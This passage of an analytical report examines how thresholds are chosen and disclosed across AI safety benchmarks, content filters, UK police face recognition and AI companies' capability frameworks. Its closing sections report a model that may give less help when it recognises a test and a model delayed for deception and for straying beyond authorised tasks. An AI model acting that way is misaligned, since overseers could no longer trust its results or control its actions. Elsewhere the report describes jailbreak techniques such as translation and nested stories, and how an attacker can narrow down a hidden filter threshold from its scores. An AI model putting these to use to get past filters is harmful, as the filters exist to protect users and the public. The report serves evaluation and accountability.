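A weight of this kind also implies how many wrongful refusals are as bad as one miss. In the million-request example, one percentage point is a single harmful request or about 10,000 harmless ones, so a three-to-one weight would equate one miss with 30,000 wrongful refusals. The index uses harmless requests on the same subjects as the harmful ones, and these are rarer than harmless requests in general. If they made up 1% of harmless traffic, one miss would equal about 300 wrongful refusals. A buyer whose own ratio is very different should look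 at the two rates separately.

The index also depends on the providers' thresholds. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through the companies' own services, so any filter there runs at the threshold the company chose. It uses no safety classifiers when it tests open-weight models, which anyone can download. This is a sensible way to estimate what a determined attacker could get from each model, because an attacker can leave the filter off a downloaded model. But it is little help to a business that would put a filter in front of an open-weight model, and it measures each system at only one operating point.

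AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, does not measure wrongful refusals. It sends a system hazardous prompts and counts the answers that violate its standard. Refusals don't count as violations, so a system that refused everything would receive the top grade.

Most of the grades are relative. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains that a good grade means the system presents no more risk than a reference set of accessible models. In version 1.0, "Good" covers systems with between half and one and a half times the reference's rate of violations, and "Very Good" covers those below half. A system that gives violating answers to 0.9% of prompts would be "Very Good" against a reference of 2%, but only "Good" if a later reference reached 1%. The top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed limit of 0.1%. Besides these grade boundaries, there are two other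 thresholds, the one in the system's own filter and the one at which the automated evaluator calls an answer a violation. MLCommons warns of substantial uncertainty from evaluator errors and the choice of prompts.

HiveTrace, which runs a leaderboard for filters, scores them by the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of harmless cases passed. This weights the two rates equally and pulls the score towards the lower one. X's advertised result would score 0.94 and Y's 0.82, even if Y's filter detected more at every false-positive rate.

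### What "medium" means in a product

Cloud companies let customers choose a filter level by name, but the names referred to different things in Google's, Microsoft's and Amazon's 2025 descriptions of their settings.

| Product | What the filter estimates | "Medium" blocks | "High" blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini API | how likely the content is to be harmful | medium and high likelihood | high likelihood only |
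| Microsoft's Azure filters | how severe the content is | medium and high severity | high severity only |
| Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails | how confident the filter is that the content is harmful | medium and high confidence | low, medium and high confidence |

A customer who moved from Google to Amazon and kept the setting on "high" would go from the most permissive active level to the strictest. "Medium" settings aren't equivalent either. At "medium", a filter based on likelihood could block a mild insult that a filter based on severity would allow, because the text is very likely to be an insult but isn't severe. A vague hint at a serious attack could have the opposite result. Google and Amazon both use likelihood, but their detectors differ, and "medium" doesn't correspond to a common false-positive rate.

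Numbers are also hard to transfer between systems. NeuralTrust, which sells a jailbreak detector, publishes the threshold for each of the detector's levels and the error rates from its own test of 21,600 prompts.

| Level | Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.95 | 91.2% | 2.1% |
| L3 | 0.85 | 92.0% | 2.3% |
| L5 | 0.65 | 92.5% | 2.7% |

The threshold falls by almost a third from L1 to L5, but the false-positive rate rises by only 0.6 points. On another vendor's scale, the same change in threshold could multiply false positives many times. None of the three levels would suit a service with a false-positive limit of 0.1%, which would need a threshold above 0.95.

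A customer comparing products can run the same harmless requests through each at every available level and record the false-positive rates. With only three or four levels per product, the rates will rarely match. If one product offers 0.3% and 2% and another offers 1%, the customer can still check whether the second product detects more at 1% than the first does at 2%. If it does, it is better on both measures than the first product at that level. Vendors could remove most of this work by adopting a common scale like Cisco's, on which each value corresponds to a fixed false-positive rate, provided they also agreed on the harmless data.

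### Jailbreak success rates

Papers on jailbreaks usually report the share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeds. A grader, often another language model, determines what counts as success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three models and judged the results with three graders. The first counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The second was a trained classifier, and the third was a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answer was.

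| | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested science-fiction stories | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |

The translation attack ranked first under the first two graders and last under the third. The researchers read 50 of the answers to it, and 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping. The graders can't be ranked by strictness, because the classifier accepted far more translated answers than the language model did, but none of the stories.

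The success rate also depends on the grader's cut-off, so two papers could report very different rates for identical answers. The third grader rated each answer from 1 to 5 for specificity and for convincingness, then converted the ratings to a score between 0 and 1. An answer counted as a success if it scored above 0.5, which 10 of the 25 possible pairs of ratings do. With a cut-off of 0.25, 19 pairs would count. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports that another grader, JADES, separates failure from success at 0.25 on its own scale.

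A grader's errors distort the result in a predictable way:

measured success = true success × grader's detection rate + (1 − true success) × grader's false-positive rate

If an attack succeeds on 10% of requests, a grader that recognises 90% of successes and mistakes 20% of failures for successes will report a 27% success rate. A researcher who knows both error rates can calculate the true rate from the reported one.

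A grader's error rates can depend on how each system writes, so using the same grader for every system is not enough to make a comparison fair. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example in which two equally safe systems appear to have attack success rates of 46% and 60% under the same grader. To compare results from different papers, researchers would need the systems' saved answers. They could then score all the answers with one grader and check a sample of its decisions by hand for each system and each attack.

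Evaluations that share a benchmark name can use different methods. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page describes two versions of a well-known test of harmful requests. The original disguises each request with 16 attack methods and grades responses with its own classifier. The version on Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard sends the requests directly and uses a different grader. A model could do well on one and badly on the other without either result being wrong.

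### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report indicators of accuracy and the "possible rate of error" for their automated moderation. The largest platforms must report the accuracy indicators separately for each official EU language. The Act itself defines neither term, so platforms can calculate these figures differently and still comply.

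Suppose a platform's software removes 100,000 posts, of which 5,000 were harmless, and leaves up another 10 million harmless posts. Users appeal 4,000 of the removals, and the platform restores 1,000 posts, all harmless.

| Possible definition of the error rate | Result |
|---|---|
| Restored posts as a share of removals | 1% |
| Harmless posts as a share of removals, estimated from a random sample | 5% |
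| Restored posts as a share of appeals | 25% |
| Harmless posts removed as a share of all harmless posts | 0.05% |

Only the last of these is a false-positive rate. A platform could lower the first by making appeals harder to file. None of the four includes harmful posts that the software missed, so a platform could improve three of them by raising its threshold and removing fewer posts.

The European Commission has issued templates that give the reports a common layout and reporting periods. But figures in the same row are comparable only if both platforms counted the same kind of error over the same kind of posts. For a fair comparison, each platform would have to randomly sample both the posts its software removed and those it left up, have reviewers label them under the same written standard, and publish the error rate for each sample. The sample of posts left up would have to be very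 large, since most of those posts are harmless.

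## What happens when implementers choose thresholds privately

Buyers and regulators can compare systems only if somebody publishes the systems' thresholds or error rates. Organisations often publish neither, and can then move a threshold without outsiders noticing. British police moved the threshold on their national face-search system this way in 2024, and documents that emerged a year later show in detail how they made the decision.

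### Searching 19 million photographs

The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody. When officers have a picture of an unknown suspect, for example from a security camera, software from Cognitec scores how similar the face is to those in the photographs and returns the best matches above a threshold. Police run about 25,000 such searches a month, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the system.

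The detection rate is the share of searches for suspects in the database that return the right photograph. The false-positive rate is the share of searches for suspects not in the database that return someone anyway. A miss may leave a crime unsolved, and a false positive puts an innocent person on a list of possible suspects. A trained operator and an investigator then check the results by eye, and police guidance treats a match as a lead that needs other evidence.

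### The laboratory's results

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, commissioned the tests from the National Physical Laboratory, the country's national measurement institute. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes searches with photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The database contained about 180,000 real custody photographs, split equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. The volunteer's photograph was also in the database in 3,513 searches and was absent in 3,914.

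With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But a search with no threshold always returns someone, even when the right person is not in the database, so the police need a threshold to limit false positives.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
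| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

The last three columns give the false-positive rate for each group. At a threshold of 0.80, the rate was 9.9% for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for white women. At 0.85, the differences in false positives were not statistically significant. At 0.90 there were no false positives, but detection rates differed, at 98% for Asian subjects, 91% for white subjects and 87% for Black subjects.

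The size of the bias depends on how one measures it. As the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the Black false-positive rate goes from about four times the white rate to more than 100 times, while the gap between the two rates shrinks from 39 percentage points to 5.5. The gap matters more to people in the database because it determines how many extra mistakes one group suffers. The ratio is also very imprecise, because the white rate at 0.80 is 0.04% with a standard error of 0.04 points, which suggests that it comes from a single volunteer. The gap itself is not in doubt, since chance would produce one this large less than once in 1,000 tests.

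These rates can't be applied directly to police searches. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, unlike many stills from security cameras. The real database is also over 100 times as large, which gives each search more chances to find a lookalike. If every photograph had the same independent chance of a false match, a rate of 0.2% on 180,000 photographs would become about 19% on 19 million. The mix of people in the real database also differs from the laboratory's equal groups, which could widen or narrow the gaps between groups.

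### A higher threshold for one month

The Home Office minister Sarah Jones gave some of the dates in a written answer to Parliament, *Police* (Jones, 2026). Others come from police documents that Wilding and Boffey reported for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | The laboratory shares draft findings of bias with the Home Office |
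| September 2024 | Police chiefs learn of the bias, and their national council then orders a higher threshold |
| The following month | The council reverses the order |
| October 2024 | Home Office ministers first learn of the bias |
| April 2025 | The laboratory delivers its final report |
| Late November 2025 | The data regulator learns of the bias |
| 4 December 2025 | The government publishes the results |

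The documents record that the higher threshold cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that would mean about 10,500 fewer results. Police forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave "results of limited benefit". The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) accepted that the change had significantly reduced the bias, but judged the harm to investigations too great. Its lead for the database told DESIblitz that the council had not taken the decision lightly and had made it to protect the public from dangerous people. The council also reissued its training and guidance, and said it was confident that these safeguards protected the public from the bias.

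This is a serious argument, because some of the lost results probably would have identified violent offenders, and a lead that an officer checks and discards may do little harm. But the fall from 56% to 14% doesn't measure how many correct matches the police lost.

By the laboratory's figures, the software found at least 92% of the volunteers who were in the database at thresholds up to 0.90. If the new threshold was in this range and the software did equally well on police photographs, the right person was in the database for at most about 15% of searches, since only 14% returned anyone at the new threshold. In that case, at least 41% of searches at the old threshold would have returned only wrong people, and the police would have lost little by giving up those results.

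Alternatively, police photographs may be so much worse than the volunteers' that correct matches often score below the new threshold. The reversal would then have recovered many real leads, but the police could have learned very little about their own searches from the laboratory's detection rates.

The police could have found out by rerunning old searches, in which investigators had later confirmed the suspect's identity, at both thresholds. If the higher threshold had lost few of the confirmed matches, the complaints would have been about losing false leads. No such test appears in the published accounts of the reversal.

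Wilding and Boffey report that the Home Office and the NPCC refused to say which threshold was in use. According to the *Summary*, the software at the police setting found the right person in over 99% of searches where that person was in the database. In the laboratory's results, detection reaches 99% at about 0.80, so the police were probably using that threshold or a lower one. The false-positive rate was 2.7% at 0.80 but 32.6% at 0.70. The government had published the detection rate at the police setting but not the false-positive rate.

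### Why complaints came from one side

Officers notice immediately when a search returns nothing, but people usually never find out that their photograph wrongly appeared in a search for someone else. The police therefore hear far more complaints about a high threshold than about a low one, and even a conscientious police chief who responds to feedback will tend to lower it. The NPCC acted on such complaints within a month, even though it had the laboratory's findings to weigh against them.

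The council's documents mention no reports of wrongful arrests from these searches up to November 2025. This is somewhat reassuring, but a force can report a wrongful arrest only if it recognises the mistake and connects it to the search. No one knows how many people officers questioned after a false match. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of face recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, told Wilding and Boffey that incorrect matches also divert police resources. Losing time to a false match is still much less serious for an officer than a police visit is for an innocent person.

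The council could reverse its decision without explaining why to anyone outside. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, met the Home Office and police bodies regularly but learned of the bias about 20 months after the Home Office had the draft findings. The ICO called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). By then it was too late to influence the 2024 choice of threshold, and the ICO could only ask for an explanation of a setting that had been in use for another year.

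It is also hard to tell who is responsible for the threshold. In March 2026, in another answer titled *Police*, Jones (2026) told Parliament that the Home Office issues no guidance on thresholds, and that a Chief Constable sets one value for all forces on the NPCC's behalf. The Home Office bought the software and commissioned the tests, and individual forces act on the results, but neither chooses the setting. Cognitec told Biometric Update, in *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, that later versions had significantly reduced the bias, while the police were still using version 5.5. Even if these statements are all true, a person who appears in a false match has no obvious place to complain about the threshold.

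### The inspection and the replacement in 2026

The police's case for the lower threshold depended on officers catching the software's mistakes. In November 2026, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary reported on how well they did this. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and some acted without making enough further enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that some users submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces.

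This weakens the defence without refuting it, because most officers may check matches properly. But reissuing guidance in 2024 had not ensured that everyone followed it, and a low threshold sends the officers who don't follow it more false matches to check.

*Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, cites the inspectorate's count of 291,341 police searches in the year to March 2026. Of these, 74% returned at least one possible match, compared with 56% before the 2024 change. The police may have lowered the threshold further, or the inspectorate may have counted differently or included other systems. A dated public record of the threshold would show whether the police lowered it further.

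A new algorithm from Idemia is due to replace Cognitec's. The Home Office expected it to be in operation in 2026, but *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says that forces can introduce it from 2027. The announcement describes the algorithm as proven to be without bias. In March, Jones had made the narrower claim that police could use it "at settings with no statistically significant bias". Cognitec's software also has such settings for false positives, at thresholds of 0.85 and above. The improvement will depend on how well the new algorithm still detects matches at its unbiased settings, and on whether police keep those settings when there are further complaints.

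The government also plans a new watchdog, independent bias testing and a legal code of practice. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) proposes giving the watchdog powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. In a statement on the consultation response (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomed the plan but asked how national technical standards would emerge and whether the watchdog would have enough resources. A duty to test for bias would not have prevented the events of 2024, because the Home Office had already commissioned a good test. The code would also have to restrict what the police may do with the threshold after a test.

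### Live cameras and different local rules

Some police forces also use live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, counted 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales using it in March 2026. These forces have been more open about their thresholds than the NPCC, but they follow different rules.

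Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* describes how thresholds differ between police forces. The Metropolitan Police used a minimum of 0.6 until July 2024 and has used 0.64 since then. South Wales Police also uses 0.64, but an officer can apply to lower it with a full written rationale. Essex Police chose 55 on a different supplier's scale, so that figure can't be compared with 0.64. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) notes that Essex later paused its live deployments after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks.

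In 2023, the laboratory tested the Metropolitan and South Wales forces' facial recognition software. Computer Weekly's *UK police double down on ‘improved’ facial recognition* reports that, at a threshold of 0.6, the laboratory found no significant difference between ethnic groups or between men and women. At 0.58 and 0.56, false positives increased and significantly more of them affected Black people. A force could therefore introduce a racial disparity by lowering its threshold from 0.6 to 0.58.

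Two forces with the same threshold can also have very different false alert rates if their watchlists differ in size. At 0.6, the software wrongly flagged one passer-by in 6,000 when the watchlist had 10,000 people, but one in 60,000 when it had 1,000. If 30,000 people walk past the camera in a day, that is about five false alerts a day with the longer list and one every two days with the shorter one. A force that declares only its threshold could multiply its false alerts tenfold by adding names to its list.

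The government table *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* gives most of the necessary details for three days at Holyhead, a Welsh ferry port: the threshold (0.64), the size of the watchlist (1,942), the number of faces seen (2,038) and the number of alerts (none). It doesn't show whether anyone on the watchlist passed unnoticed. In October 2026, Immigration Enforcement adopted rules for its own live deployments, including accuracy thresholds (McConvey, 2026, *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement*).

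### Amazon's default and Amazon's advice

A provider can recommend a safe threshold but ship the product with a different default. In July 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition service, at its default threshold of 80% to compare all 535 members of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. The service wrongly matched 28 members, and nearly 40% of them were people of colour, who made up about a fifth of Congress.

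Amazon objected that the ACLU's 80% setting was too low for identifying people. It first said it advised police to use at least 95%, and soon afterwards gave the figure as 99%. Amazon also reported that it had repeated the test at 99% against about 30 times as many faces and found no false matches. The objection was fair, but Amazon did not say how many correct matches the service would miss at 99%. An officer might also mistake the percentages, which are similarity scores, for probabilities.

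The advice was not binding. In January 2019 the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, one of the service's best-known police customers, told the news site Gizmodo that it did not use a confidence threshold. Its officers looked at the closest matches regardless of their scores. If a false match had led to a wrongful arrest, Amazon could have said that the sheriff's office ignored its advice, and the sheriff's office could have said that the product allowed any setting.

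Amazon could have prevented this by requiring a 99% confidence threshold in its contracts with police or by making it the default for their accounts. Enforcing the contract term would have been difficult but possible, because Amazon controlled access to the service. In June 2020 it suspended police use of Rekognition.

### Flags without visible cut-offs

When a provider does not disclose its threshold, deployers may consider setting their own. OpenAI's moderation service returns both scores and flags but keeps the threshold private. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes an image that the service flagged for violence at a score of only 0.35. The user wanted to avoid blocking harmless pictures of weapons or skulls, and asked whether to ignore any flag with a score below 0.5.

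Nobody in the thread could say what a threshold of 0.5 would do. It might have removed mainly false alarms, or it might have let through much of the violent content that OpenAI meant to catch. The flag showed that OpenAI's threshold for violence was 0.35 or lower, but not why OpenAI had chosen it or what error rates it produced. Another user suggested that OpenAI return the threshold along with each flag.

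The thread is undated, and OpenAI may have published its cut-offs since then. A published cut-off would explain why the service flagged the image, but without error rates it would not help the deployer choose a better value.

### Would disclosure help people evade detection?

The best argument for secrecy is that people who know a threshold can stay just below it. This argument applies when they can measure and control the quantity the system scores. American banks, for example, must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers split their deposits to avoid the report. A bank with an internal alert for split deposits would have good reason to hide the amount that triggers it.

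The argument is much weaker for the Police National Database. A burglar who knows the threshold is 0.80 can't calculate the score a blurred doorbell camera image will receive. Someone who knew the police used a very high threshold might worry less about being seen, but that is a small advantage compared with wearing a mask, which works at any threshold.

Filters on AI services fall in between. An attacker who sees only whether a request was blocked can try new wordings until one passes, without knowing the threshold. If the service also returns scores, the attacker can narrow down the threshold quickly. If one image is flagged at 0.35 and another is allowed at 0.33, the threshold lies between the two. Hiding the threshold therefore deprives honest deployers of useful information and delays a determined attacker only briefly. Hiding the scores gives better protection, because they show an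 attacker whether each change to the wording is helping.

Where secrecy is justified, the organisation can still disclose the threshold to an auditor. The ICO could have seen the police threshold in 2024 without any suspect learning it. But its complaint shows that regular meetings are not enough, because the Home Office and the police decided what to mention. A regulator needs a right to be notified of each change and its reasons within a fixed time. Disclosure to a regulator also helps a wrongly matched person less than public disclosure would, because that person has to trust that the regulator looked at the right figures and was willing to act.

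An organisation can instead publish its error rates and withhold the threshold. This is usually better for the public, because readers can't interpret a threshold like 0.80 without test results, but anyone can understand that one search in 20 returns the wrong person. The organisation has to publish both error rates, and the false-positive rate for each group, or it can pick the flattering ones, as the *Summary* did with "over 99%". Readers can sometimes work out the threshold from the rates, as with the police figure. If that would help evaders, the organisation can publish upper limits instead of exact rates.

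### Do local conditions justify private settings?

The other defence of private choice is that no single threshold suits everyone. The National Physical Laboratory says that the police may need to adjust the threshold to the quality of their photographs. The right threshold also depends on the purpose of the search. Police also use the database to identify people who have died. A false match that a pathologist will check does much less harm than one that sends officers to someone's door, so a force might reasonably want a lower threshold when identifying the dead.

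A force can choose its own threshold and publish it with the reason, as the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police have largely done for live cameras. A national standard could then limit the error rates for each purpose and leave the threshold to the force. The case for letting forces choose doesn't justify the police chiefs' decision in 2024 to set one value for the whole country.

Local declarations have a practical weakness because a single force may have too little data to measure its own error rates. The cameras at Holyhead scanned 2,038 faces without a false alert. Even if those faces were a random sample, the true rate could be as high as about one in 680, far worse than the one in 60,000 that the laboratory measured at a lower threshold with a shorter watchlist. Forces would have to pool their results, or rely on a shared national test and check that their own cameras and photographs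 resemble those used in it.

Publication can also be delayed. A police force that lowers its threshold to find a murder suspect may not want to announce this during the search. It could record the new value, the reason and an end date when it makes the change, send the record to the regulator, and publish it after the investigation.

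## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

AI companies that promise to add safeguards once a model becomes too dangerous usually describe the danger in words, whereas British police had a numerical threshold, though they kept it private. By December 2025, twelve companies had published such promises in documents called safety frameworks. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, according to Anterola and colleagues.

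### From a description to a decision

A capability threshold combines a description of a dangerous ability, tests that stand in for it, and a response the company promises. The company makes choices about each part, as OpenAI did in 2026 for a model called Astra.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. A model also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

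Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some answers had leaked into the training data, so it built another test from 20 newer flaws, on which Astra far outperformed its predecessor. In tests led by experts, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. These results are strong evidence of dangerous skill, but the description of Critical gives no number for "many" systems, so another company could have placed the same results below Critical without contradicting the wording.

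OpenAI also had to decide how much evidence to require before acting. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI acted on that finding, and by 1 September it believed that Astra was Critical. Acting without proof will restrict some harmless models, but waiting for it will mean releasing some dangerous ones. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI added monitoring whenever Astra used tools and had paused some training for two weeks.

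The promised response is also open to interpretation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks, and for a Critical model this requirement applies even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what is sufficient, the company's leaders can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them.

In the same post, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Classifiers and account monitoring should stop some of the remaining 8.5%, but the post doesn't give a miss rate for the safeguards combined or a maximum allowed rate.

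### What each company promises on cyberattacks

The companies' cyber thresholds differ in what they measure, and Anthropic has none.

| Company | What triggers the response |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (September 2025 wording) | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| OpenAI, High | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
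| OpenAI, Critical | The abilities that OpenAI found in Astra |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold |

Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much harm a model adds in the world, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. If companies learned to repair flaws faster, the same model would add less harm and might fall below Google DeepMind's threshold but would still meet OpenAI's.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. In an earlier policy, Anthropic mentioned cyberattacks but called the exact threshold unclear, and it dropped the category in the February 2026 version.

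The other two frameworks are also changing. An April 2026 update to Google DeepMind's announcement (2025) added "tracked capability levels" in some domains. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes these levels but finds that the framework "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability". OpenAI is rewriting its framework because models are approaching or reaching its critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

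Two models released in April 2026 show the differences in practice. Testers gave both a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classed the model as High, added safeguards and started an access programme for trusted users. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, but this triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy. A company can restrict hacking help without a capability threshold, as Anthropic did with the classifiers on Fable 5, but outsiders then have no prior promise to hold it to.

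### Expected harm as a common unit

Anterola and colleagues try to translate these descriptions into a single unit, the expected harm in a year. For each type of attack, they calculate:

expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

Their estimate for ransomware and similar attacks on large companies, with a model at the level of Mythos Preview, works like this:

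1. Without AI, attackers make 50,000 attempts a year.
2. The model adds 10%, or 5,000 attempts.
3. It succeeds in 60% of them, its rate in the simulated attack, which gives 3,000 successes.
4. Each success costs $4 million, so the added harm is $12 billion a year.

The same calculation for nine other types of attack brings the total to $67.9 billion. This total assumes that anyone can use the model through a public service. For other ways of releasing it, the harm is multiplied by an exposure factor, which is 2 for a model that anyone can download, because users can copy it and remove its safeguards.

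| Release | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | $135.8 billion |
| Public service | $67.9 billion |
| Public service with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | less than $0.01 billion |

They compare these totals with $1 billion, a figure California uses to define catastrophic risk. To bring the totals below that figure, safeguards would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of a public service's. The threshold therefore takes the release decision into account, which a test of the model alone cannot do.

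### The assumptions behind the cyber figure

All the totals scale with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year (90% confidence interval $100 billion to $1 trillion). The paper uses judgement to divide this sum among the ten types of attack.

The measured hacking skill has little effect on the estimated harm. A model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion of harm, and going from no completions to six in ten raises the total by only 36%, to $67.9 billion. Phishing, scams and other attacks by less skilled criminals account for 73% of that total. For these attacks, the paper assumes that AI adds 10% to 20% more attempts and makes them somewhat more successful. If the dollar figure determined the threshold, models with no demonstrated ability to attack a network on their own would already exceed it.

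The 60% success rate is also doubtful outside the simulation. The paper's own stage-by-stage estimate for a similar attack is 8.4%, which would reduce the $12 billion in the worked example to about $1.7 billion. Anterola and colleagues do not resolve the discrepancy.

The total for vetted customers depends on guesses about how well vetting works. The paper assumes that vetting removes at least 99.5% of the harm from less skilled attackers. If it removed only 97%, the total would be about $1.7 billion instead of $0.32 billion, and the model would fail the test it now passes.

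The calculation also leaves out defenders, who can use the same models to find and repair flaws. If defenders prevented three-quarters of the harm from less skilled attackers, the total for a public service would fall to $30.7 billion.

The paper's strongest claim is that a public service exceeds $1 billion whichever estimate of cybercrime costs is right. The claim holds if any one of these objections is correct, but not if all of them are. The total would be about $0.55 billion if defenders neutralised the less skilled attacks, the success rate against large companies were 8.4%, and cybercrime cost $100 billion a year.

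Another problem with the $1 billion comparison, which the paper acknowledges, is that California's figure applies to a single incident, whereas the paper adds up a year of crimes. Its largest item is 1.9 million successful phishing attacks costing $10,000 each. These attacks matter, but the companies wrote their thresholds to prevent catastrophes. The method is therefore more useful for showing what to measure, such as how many criminals pass a vetting check, than for setting a limit in dollars.

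### Why there is no number for biology

The formula applies equally well to biological weapons, but none of its three quantities can be observed. The number of sophisticated modern attacks is effectively zero, nobody has seen how often a complete attempt succeeds, and the harm is hypothetical. Experts can estimate each value, but there is no record of attacks to check their estimates against.

Tests of AI models don't fill the gap. Anterola and colleagues found no test that leaves room for better models to score higher, that several organisations have validated, and that covers an attack from planning to release. Many tests measure knowledge, and models already score near the maximum on some. But a person with perfect plans may still fail at the physical work. If the physical steps succeed once in 1,000 attempts, better planning can't raise the overall chance of success above one in 1,000.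 That limit will rise if automated laboratories and biological design software make the physical steps easier.

Anthropic's trials with people come closest to covering the whole process. Help from Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores for written protocols by 1.82, and help from Opus 4.5 multiplied them by 1.97, just below the warning level of 2.0 that Anthropic had set in advance. The next model appeared slightly less helpful. With small samples and no confidence intervals, nobody can tell whether the true multiplier for Opus 4.5 is below 2.0 or whether the decline is real. A model that recognises the trial as a test may also give less help than it could.

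### How outsiders judge the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices in the group would have scored 54%, so every company could raise its score considerably by using methods that others have already adopted.

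Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The frameworks used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions, so an outsider can't show that a company accepted too much risk.

The scores measure how far written commitments match one view of good practice, which comes from an earlier proposal led by one of the study's own authors. The scoring involves judgement, and a company's conduct could be better or worse than its written commitments. Several frameworks, including Anthropic's, have changed since the study, so the ranking may be out of date.

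In October 2026, METR published a review of the section of Anthropic's risk report in which the company argued that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because Anthropic's models were not capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of its safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

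An argument that relies on a model's limited capabilities can fail for the next model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its case with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The same section lists as limitations that this claim could be wrong and that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. More outsiders are now gaining this kind of access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that METR and three other organisations would evaluate OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company.

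### Two decisions of autumn 2026

OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a later version of the model it had declared Critical. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing a Wall Street Journal article. The Journal described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

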